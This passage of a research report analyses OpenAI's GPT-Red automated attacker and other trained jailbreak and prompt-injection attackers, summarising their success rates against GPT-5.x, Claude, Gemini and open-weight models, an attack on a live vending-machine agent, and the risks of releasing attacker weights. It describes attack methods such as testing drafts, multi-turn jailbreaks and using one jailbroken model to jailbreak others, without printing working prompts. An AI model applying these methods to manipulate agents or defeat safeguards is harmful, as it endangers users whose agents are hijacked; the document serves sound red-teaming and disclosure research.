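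### Results on unfamiliar tasks

GPT-Red's best-known result comes from a rerun of a public prompt-injection competition (He, Zharmagambetov et al., 2026). According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, but GPT-5.1 may not have been new to it, since it trained against a range of OpenAI's past models.

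The comparison with people is loose because OpenAI used an internal replica of the competition, and GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before choosing one. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to GPT-5.1, and much better when it could test drafts first. If each draft had an independent 13% chance of working, an attacker that tested 13 drafts would find a working one in about 84% of scenarios.

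The original competition also judged whether an attack stayed hidden from the user, who usually sees only the agent's final reply. OpenAI's descriptions of the rerun don't mention this condition. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may think of kinds of attack that it wouldn't generate.

GPT-5.5 is a better baseline for measuring what the training added, because GPT-Red started from it. With the same number of test queries in the replica, GPT-Red succeeded more often. The researchers also had both models try to steal data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. So the training improved the attacker, but by less than the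 gap between 13% and 84% suggests.

The most realistic test was against Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and was made by Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

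This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work against a real product. It is weaker evidence of transfer between models, because the simulation closely matched the real system and OpenAI doesn't name the model behind Vendy. The post gives no success rates for GPT-Red against models from Anthropic, Google or any other developer, so it doesn't show whether an attacker trained entirely on OpenAI's models would work against theirs.

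### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Most of the rules in these tests are easy for a program to check, such as never revealing a PIN, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles requests for dangerous information.

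One class of direct injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on Sol. Training can evidently remove most of a weakness once the developer has plenty of examples of it. It is harder to tell whether the model also learns to resist attacks it hasn't seen.

Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out several sets of tasks, and all tasks in which agents write code, from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that over 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. If OpenAI picked those attacks for their success on older models, the first figure is somewhat inflated,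 but the second is not. GPT-5.6 has therefore learned more than a list of prompts to ignore, though a substantial share of the strongest attacks still work.

It seems to have been important that the attacker kept learning. In the smaller self-play experiment, defenders became more robust on separate tests when the attacker trained alongside them than when it was fixed. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it doesn't refuse legitimate requests more often. The reward for finishing the task was meant to prevent both problems.

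There was no comparable improvement against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol does about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers that pursue a harmful request over several messages. OpenAI considers this test provisional, but the result is what we would expect if training mostly protects a model against the type of attack it trained on. GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks and long conversations, and the attacks it supplied for GPT-5.6 were prompt injections.

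According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%. It also did better than earlier models against conversational jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training and describes as quite different from those used in training. That result is better evidence of general resistance than the GPT-5.6 results, although OpenAI built these attackers too.

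### Why resisting GPT-Red isn't enough

The success rates for indirect injections can't be compared directly with the 84% figure, because they are averages over individual attempts, while the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. An attacker that first succeeded on its 25th attempt in every scenario, and then stopped, would succeed in 4% of attempts but 100% of scenarios.

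The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes a similar criticism, pointing out that a rate of about 3.8% produces many successes over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% chance on each would give a 32% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 85% in fifty. But OpenAI tested the models without the additional safeguards in its products, so these figures aren't estimates of how often a real attack would succeed.

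The table compares two tests of the GPT-5.6 models. The first column gives GPT-Red's success rates for indirect injections, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second gives the share of known attacks that each model failed to resist in OpenAI's tests of web search and of agents that call software functions.

| Model | GPT-Red, indirect injections | Known attacks on search and function calls |
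|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 10.3% |

Luna was the most resistant of the three models to GPT-Red and the least resistant to the known attacks, though the differences were small. All three failed more often against the known attacks than against GPT-Red, which is supposed to be the stronger attacker. The tasks differed, so this doesn't show that the known attacks are stronger. But a model's failure rate against GPT-Red can't be used as a measure of its resistance to prompt injection in general.

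The notation from the first section makes the underlying problem clear. If $\theta_{\text{Red}}$ is GPT-Red's weights and $T'$ is GPT-5.6, then on any given set of tasks

$$\max_{\theta} J_{T'}(\theta) \;\ge\; J_{T'}(\theta_{\text{Red}})$$

The best possible attacker does at least as well as GPT-Red, so GPT-Red's success rate is a lower limit on the best attacker's. OpenAI's training lowered GPT-Red's success rate. It may well have lowered the best attacker's too, but measuring GPT-Red again can't establish that.

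The order of training also matters, because GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used its attacks on GPT-5.6. Only GPT-5.6 could therefore learn from the other model's final version. GPT-Red could still revise its prompts during a test, but it had not learned from attacking the new model. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measure its success on new tasks. The extra training would probably help, since OpenAI says in its post that continued self-play has uncovered new threats that can break existing models. Yin and colleagues' results showed that an attacker from outside OpenAI has already done much better against Luna and Terra, the smaller GPT-5.6 models.

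All the GPT-Red figures come from OpenAI, and TechRepublic concludes that independent testing is still needed to show whether they hold in other applications. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that self-play is a good approach and the results look very promising. She also expects human expertise to remain very important, and said it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. It is probably most needed for extended conversations and attacks that use images, where GPT-Red is still weak.

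### Keeping it inside the company

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that the malicious abilities it trained into the attacker stay "out of the hands of adversarial actors". Its products can still benefit because they learn from GPT-Red's attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous for anyone else to use, a stronger claim than OpenAI's post makes.

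OpenAI's researchers are also confident that nobody could easily build an equivalent of GPT-Red. They told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on it for more than a year, with the computing resources of one of the world's richest companies. They may be right about an attacker as general as GPT-Red, but a less general one can still find some of the same weaknesses.

Outside researchers found an attack very similar to the class that worked so well on GPT-5.1. They found it while studying gpt-oss-20b for a competition that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to look for flaws in that open-weight model. OpenAI says that GPT-Red discovered its version before the researchers first described theirs, and it has since acknowledged their work in its paper. The similar attacks suggest that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.1 shared this weakness, though a single prompt that worked on both models would be stronger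 evidence. The researchers had no access to GPT-Red and were studying a model that anyone can download, so withholding GPT-Red did not keep this kind of attack secret.

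## Releasing a trained attacker: what has been published and what it adds to the risk

OpenAI kept GPT-Red inside the company, but several academic groups have published at least part of the attackers they trained. They can release four things separately: the attacker's weights, the code that trains it, the tasks used in training, and transcripts of its attacks. Anyone with the weights can start attacking the same day, while people with only the code must first train their own attacker.

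### What each project has released

| Attacker | Researchers | Released or promised | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG-Plus (2024) | Kumar and colleagues | The model, on request | Applicants must state their affiliation and purpose |
| SLINGSHOT (February 2026) | Nellessen and Kachman | Checkpoints (saved weights), code, evaluation logs and tasks, plus full transcripts for open-weight targets | Release follows contact with model developers; no prompts that worked on commercial models |
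| TRACE (2026) | *Not All Turns Matter* | Code | Main text mentions no release of weights |
| Staged attacker (September 2026) | Yin and colleagues | Code | Main text mentions no release of weights |
| GPT-Red (July 2026) | OpenAI | Results and a technical paper | OpenAI keeps the model |

SLINGSHOT promises the fullest release, but its exceptions are odd. To prevent immediate exploitation, Nellessen and Kachman withhold the prompts that worked on commercial models. But the checkpoint they promise to release wrote those prompts and could quickly write similar ones, so withholding them protects the commercial models only until the weights come out. They publish full transcripts for open-weight models, whose weaknesses are likely to last longer. Google can change Gemini for every user at once, but nobody can update the copies of Qwen2.5 that other companies have already downloaded and built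 into their agents.

### When release adds to the harm

The argument against releasing an attacker's weights needs four premises:

- The attacker works on closed models in use today, without further training.
- It works on requests it did not practise.
- The people who would misuse it have no other tool that works as well.
- Developers can't fix the weakness before somebody uses it.

For one person with a harmful aim, the expected harm that release adds is roughly

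$$\Delta = h\,(p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})$$

where $h$ is the harm if the person succeeds, $p_{\text{with}}$ is the chance of success with the released attacker, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the chance with the best alternative. The first two premises make $p_{\text{with}}$ high and the third makes $p_{\text{without}}$ low. The fourth is about how long the difference lasts. As with the untrained baselines, the difference matters more than the success rate, so a weak attacker can add more risk than a strong one if nothing else works on its target.

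### Success on models in use

There is good evidence that some attackers work on closed models without further training. Transluce's attacker, trained only on gpt-oss-20b, reached 95% on Grok 4. With ten attempts, the staged attacker succeeded in more than a fifth of cases on each of six unseen models. Yin and colleagues add that someone attacking an application may not need to know which model it uses.

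But the same attackers mostly failed on the most resistant models they faced, with success rates of 0% on Claude Opus 4.1 and 7% on GPT-5.6-Sol. The experiments also mostly test models rather than finished products, which may have additional filters and monitoring. Yin and colleagues ran all of their experiments in the simulated environments of public benchmarks.

If a company watches for suspicious requests, the number of failed attempts matters as much as the success rate. SLINGSHOT's results include the average number of attempts before the first success, counting only tasks that the attacker solved at least once in 100 attempts.

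| Target | Plain request | SLINGSHOT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.1 | 65.8 |

On DeepSeek, SLINGSHOT would leave an agent's operator very little to notice. On Gemini, the only closed model in the study on which it did well, it needed almost as many attempts as plain requests. The comparison probably understates SLINGSHOT's advantage slightly, because its average includes harder tasks on which plain requests never succeeded.

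Nellessen and Kachman argue that developers can't rely only on detecting suspicious use, since an attacker can learn a model's weaknesses on private hardware before sending it anything. This is right in principle, but their figures support it well for DeepSeek and hardly at all for Gemini.

### Success on requests it did not practise

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA set out to train an attacker for goals it had never seen (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026). They point out that most trained attackers learn from classifiers for offensive or criminal content. These classifiers are likely to miss newer kinds of misbehaviour, such as leaking data or recommending software packages that don't exist.

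Their attacker, based on Qwen3-8B, receives a goal in ordinary language. A much larger Qwen model writes examples of the goal and a scoring guide, and a judge model uses the guide to assign the reward. The goals come from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. The researchers trained on some of these goals and held back others. They scored attacks on the held-back goals with garak's own detectors, which had played no part in training, so an attacker that had only learned to exploit the training judge's scoring would gain nothing on this test.

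Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against three open-weight models and found that they outperformed an untrained Qwen3-8B attacker on both practised and new goals. This baseline was fairly strong because the untrained model got the same detailed instructions. The tests used only two targets, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, which are both small open-weight models, so the results are evidence that an attacker can generalise to new goals but not that it can do so on a closed model.

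The staged attacker offers some evidence on closed models. The version that finished training on GPT-5.6-Luna had practised only on code repositories from the AgentDyn benchmark. On AgentDyn, it succeeded against Luna in 66% of single attempts, and its success rate was 88% with ten attempts. It remained effective on unfamiliar tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, where the rates were 42% and 73%.

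Other tests of new requests are less demanding than they look. Nellessen and Kachman produced SLINGSHOT's pool of 575 tasks by writing a smaller number of scenarios and varying them, for example by asking for a passport number instead of a social security number. They split the pool into training and test tasks by difficulty, so variants of one scenario could be in both sets. If they are, the 67% success rate on "unseen" tasks comes partly from familiar scenarios.

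Transluce trained and tested its attackers on the same 48 dangerous requests, but someone who wants an answer to one of them doesn't need an attacker that works on other requests.

### What people can already do without it

Hagendorff and colleagues tested how well unmodified reasoning models could jailbreak other models. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. For each conversation, the attacker received written instructions and a harmful request, then had ten turns with a target model and no further human help. Each attacker tried all 70 requests on each of nine targets, so the targets received 25,200 messages in all. The requests covered seven areas, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm.

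Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5. The researchers counted only a 5 as a jailbreak, and reserved that score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. When they scored 100 answers themselves, their average scores were close to the judges'. They could not check whether all the guidance was accurate.

The overall success rate was 97%, but this counts a request as a success if any attacker got a top score from any target in any of 36 conversations. If all conversations were independent and equally hard, a 9% chance of success in each would produce about the same result. The rates for individual targets are more informative, and the table gives the seven that the article reports in its main text.

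| Target | Requests on which at least one of the four attackers succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 70 |

The attackers' results varied almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 63 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on only 9. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, or acted as if its role were to prevent a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation after detecting that the jailbreak had worked.

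Two control experiments suggest that the attackers contributed something. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring answer to only 3 of the 70. When they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, it drew four top-scoring answers out of 900. In the main experiment, the share of top-scoring answers ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential, but they tested only one non-reasoning model on ten requests, which is weak evidence. Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker even though it does reason.

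The experiment doesn't test Hagendorff and colleagues' claim that non-experts can now jailbreak models this way, because no non-experts took part. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work. The attackers succeeded with detailed instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing, and mostly used strategies that those instructions suggested. So some of the skill was in the instructions, which the researchers share only with other researchers who request them. An experienced person could probably write something similar, but a beginner might not be able to.

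*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) describes a way around the safeguards that stop closed models from acting as attackers. An experienced tester prepared a conversation with one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ended with the model willing to help with jailbreaks. The researchers then gave the unedited conversation to 12 other models and versions from four developers, and it worked on 10 of them.

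Of the two models that failed, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing, and DeepSeek-R1 took the harmful request as one it was meant to carry out itself. DeepSeek-R1 was among the best attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, so it probably failed here because of the prompt's wording, not a lack of ability.

Kritz and colleagues tested the resulting attackers on 200 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of them against GPT-4o, matching experienced human testers. OpenAI's o3 did best against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 60.5%, but some existing attacks did better. To reach these rates, an attacker could try its own strategy and then eight written by people, with up to ten rounds for each, and could read its earlier failures before every new round. No attacker was useful in the first round.

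The alternatives to a trained attacker also improve, whether or not anyone releases one. Kritz and colleagues had models attack copies of themselves, and report that success rose over 12 months by 28% for Claude models and 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. A later model can score higher because it attacks better or because it resists less, and either would raise $p_{\text{without}}$.

### What training adds to that

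These results make the third premise doubtful for easy targets, since someone who wants to jailbreak GPT-4o doesn't need a trained attacker. The premise is more plausible for resistant targets. On Claude Sonnet 4, Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers together succeeded on 3% of requests. Transluce's attackers reached 18% and 26% after training only on gpt-oss-20b, and 92% after training on Claude Sonnet 4 itself. The gap is wide, though its exact size means little because the requests and the standards for success differed. On the GPT-5.6 models, the untrained version of the staged attacker never succeeded.

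However, training does not guarantee a better attack. *Not All Turns Matter* reports the TRACE researchers' test of Jailbreak-R1, a 2025 attacker trained through reinforcement learning to write single prompts. It succeeded on an average of 26% of requests to three open-weight models, while the small untrained model from which TRACE started averaged 29%. On gpt-oss-20b, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 3% of requests and the untrained model on 21%. The untrained model had more chances because it could send up to five messages per conversation, but someone choosing between the two would still have done better with it. Each release therefore needs its own comparison with what people could use instead.

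The strongest alternatives to a trained attacker fail many times before they succeed. Kritz and colleagues' attackers learn from their failures on the target itself, where the developer can see them. A trained attacker has already been through most of its failures on other models. In most cases, releasing one probably just reduces the number of visible attempts a person needs to defeat a model they could eventually have defeated anyway.

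A person seeking harmful information can also train an open-weight model further to remove its safeguards, then ask it directly. This is easy to do, which is partly why Kritz and colleagues chose not to build attackers from open-weight models. Jailbreaking a closed model helps that person only to the extent that its answer is better than the open-weight model's. The International AI Safety Report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones in 2025, so the difference may be small for many requests, though it could be decisive for the hardest ones.

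This objection doesn't apply to prompt injection. A thief who wants to empty someone's account has to defeat the agent the victim uses, and a modified Llama is no substitute for it. Attackers such as SLINGSHOT and the staged attacker also target other people's agents. It is therefore easier to argue that releasing them adds risk than to argue the same of an attacker that only extracts information.

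Even there, the added risk isn't overwhelming. GPT-5.5 had no attack training, yet it beat human testers in OpenAI's replica of a competition once it could test its drafts. A person with access to a strong general model already has a capable injection attacker if they have permission to use it this way or can trick it into helping. Neither Hagendorff and colleagues nor Kritz and colleagues tested targets as recent as GPT-5.6, so their results don't show whether ordinary models could do the same today.

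### How fast developers can respond

Nellessen and Kachman think the attacker has the advantage. They argue that a robust defence requires retraining a model on a massive scale, while their attacker was cheap to train and used no human examples. The staged attacker's results on Muse Spark support this view, since after further training on one version, the attacker also did well against the next.

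Developers have faster options than retraining. Within hours, a company could add a fixed instruction to every message its model receives. Hagendorff and colleagues tested an instruction that told the target to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful help. On ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer, and the average of the highest scores fell from 4.0 to 2.6. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate requests the instruction would block, and the attacker was a general-purpose model that had not been trained to get around it.

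The owner of an attacker model can train it against a fix like this one, so a low success rate just after a patch is little evidence of how well the attacker will do over the following month. But this training requires access to the patched model. If that model is closed, the company can see the attempts and respond to them too. The fourth premise is strongest for open-weight models, because the owner can train the attacker in private and the operators of old copies may never install a fix.

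### What release is good for

Other researchers can check claims about an attacker only if they can run the attacker. Two groups measured very different success rates for AmpleGCG on GPT-3.5. Nobody would have noticed the disagreement if only AmpleGCG's makers had been able to test the attacker. Lack of access also limits comparisons. Kritz and colleagues left a rival called GOAT out of their comparison because its attacker model was private. Yin and colleagues mention that GPT-Red reportedly works on the strongest models, but they had neither the model nor its full training recipe.

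Weak attackers also make defences look better than they are. Yin and colleagues give this as their main reason for publishing, and one of their results is an example. A fixed injection rarely worked on the Qwen model trained to resist prompt injection, but their attacker succeeded about half the time with a single attempt. A company that tested with only the fixed injection could reasonably have considered the model safe enough to use.

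The TRACE researchers tested defensive training on Qwen2.5-7B. They collected successful attacks on the model, identified the messages that led to each success, and trained the model to prefer safer responses to those messages. The table compares the result with two earlier training methods for conversational safety. The middle columns give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | TRACE's attacker | Two other conversational attacks, average | Single-prompt attacks (WildGuard) | School mathematics score |
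|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 49% | 36% | 86.5% |
| SafeMT | 28% | 6% | 42% | 81.0% |
| MUSE-D | 51% | 19% | 13% | 82.5% |
| Trained with TRACE's attacks | 9% | 9% | 8% | 84.5% |

Training with TRACE's attacks gave the best protection against TRACE and against the single prompts, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. SafeMT did slightly better against the other two conversational attacks. The defence thus generalised, though its advantage over other defences was largest against TRACE, the attacker that supplied its training data. *Not All Turns Matter* doesn't say in its main text whether the attacker could train against the repaired model. If it couldn't, the attacker would probably regain some of its success with more training.

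Defenders might get most of this benefit from a collection of attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, without the weights of the model that wrote them. But OpenAI also found that defenders became more robust when the attacker kept learning. A developer who wants that extra robustness needs a working attacker, or at least the code to train one.

Large companies can train their own attacker models, but a hospital that adapts an open-weight model for its patients, or a small firm with an unusual product, probably has no one who can. Padmakumar and colleagues' design would suit such users well, because they could describe a behaviour that worries them in ordinary language and get attacks that try to elicit it. They would not need an automatic test for that behaviour while the attacker trains.

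The most convenient attacker for a small developer is also the most convenient one for a criminal. Both want it to work immediately, on an unfamiliar model and for a new goal. They differ mainly in how many failures they can tolerate. A developer can attack its own model 10,000 times without consequences, whereas an outsider risks losing their account. Defenders therefore benefit more than criminals from an attacker that finds many weaknesses slowly, but the advantage shifts to criminals if the attacker nearly always succeeds on the first attempt.

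By this standard, SALSA would be a fairly safe release, because its individual suffixes rarely work. SLINGSHOT warrants more caution, at least for agents built on Qwen2.5-32B or DeepSeek. It would help if researchers reported the number of attempts for every target, as Nellessen and Kachman did.

### How weights differ from a published prompt

Nobody can withdraw a prompt or a model's weights after they are published. A prompt loses its value once developers block it or train their models to refuse it. A trained attacker can still generate new prompts after that, and anyone who has its weights can train it further against the patched model.

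The size of the difference depends on how varied the attacker's prompts are. The weights of a repetitive attacker such as RL-Hammer's are little more useful than a single prompt. SLINGSHOT's attacker also converged on one style, so a developer who trained a model to resist the whole style might stop most of what the released checkpoint can write. But Nellessen and Kachman found several versions of that style in separate training runs, so someone with the code could probably find another version that still works.

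Published weights also lower the skill an attack requires. A person who copies a published prompt has to adapt it to each new purpose and work out what went wrong when it fails. An attacker model such as TRACE's reads the target's reply and writes the next message itself. The reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues used also do this, but a model like TRACE's is more useful to a criminal because nobody trained it to stop when it detects a jailbreak.

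### Options between secrecy and full release

**Vetted access.** Kumar and colleagues share AmpleGCG-Plus only with people who apply, and Hagendorff and colleagues do the same with their instructions, test requests and transcripts. This keeps out casual misuse, but a stated purpose is hard to verify, and a recipient can copy the files to anyone. A group could prevent copying by keeping the attacker on its own computers and running it against models that developers submit. Developers would get the results and the successful prompts, but not the attacker's weights. They would have to trust the group with unreleased models, and somebody would have to pay for the service.

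Nellessen and Kachman plan to delay SLINGSHOT's release but set no date. A delay is useful if model developers receive the attacker, or a good sample of its prompts, before the release. Otherwise they learn only that a problem exists. The right length also depends on the model. A company can update a closed model in weeks, but a longer delay does not protect copies of an open-weight model that nobody maintains.

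Publishing an attacker's code but withholding its trained weights gives some protection, and how much depends on the training target. Someone with TRACE's code can train an attacker against an open-weight model within hours, without any company seeing it happen. Withholding the weights then delays a skilled person by perhaps a day, though it still stops people who couldn't run the training at all.

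The staged attacker is different because all its training targets were closed models. At the rate of the earlier PISmith run, its three stages would take about 80,000 queries, all visible to OpenAI. Publishing the code but not the weights makes good sense here, because anyone who had the weights could avoid paying for those queries and revealing them to OpenAI, and the attacker also transfers to other companies' models.

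By that reasoning, releasing the code without the weights gives the least protection when the attacker was trained on open-weight models, the kind this report is mainly about. Anyone considering publishing the code should assume that a capable reader will soon have the weights, and decide on that basis whether to publish either.

A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's model would normally report it to that company, but if the flaw transfers, the other affected developers need to know too. The text that Kritz and colleagues prepared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked on models from OpenAI and Google, so a report to Anthropic alone would have left the other two exposed.

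Researchers could test an attacker on other companies' models before publishing, then send each developer the prompts that worked on its model and give them all the same publication date. Sending each company only its own results would limit leaks and keep competitors from learning about each other's weaknesses. The companies would also need to know that others had the same problem, because a developer that fixes its model early and describes the fix publicly could reveal the flaw in other companies' models.

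A weakness in an open-weight model has to be reported to the businesses that run the model as well as to its developer. Alibaba can repair the next version of Qwen, but businesses are still running the current one, and there is no complete list of them. A public warning may be the only way to reach them, though it also reaches everyone who would exploit the flaw. To limit that risk, the warning can describe the kind of attack and how to restrict an agent's permissions without including a working prompt or the attacker model.
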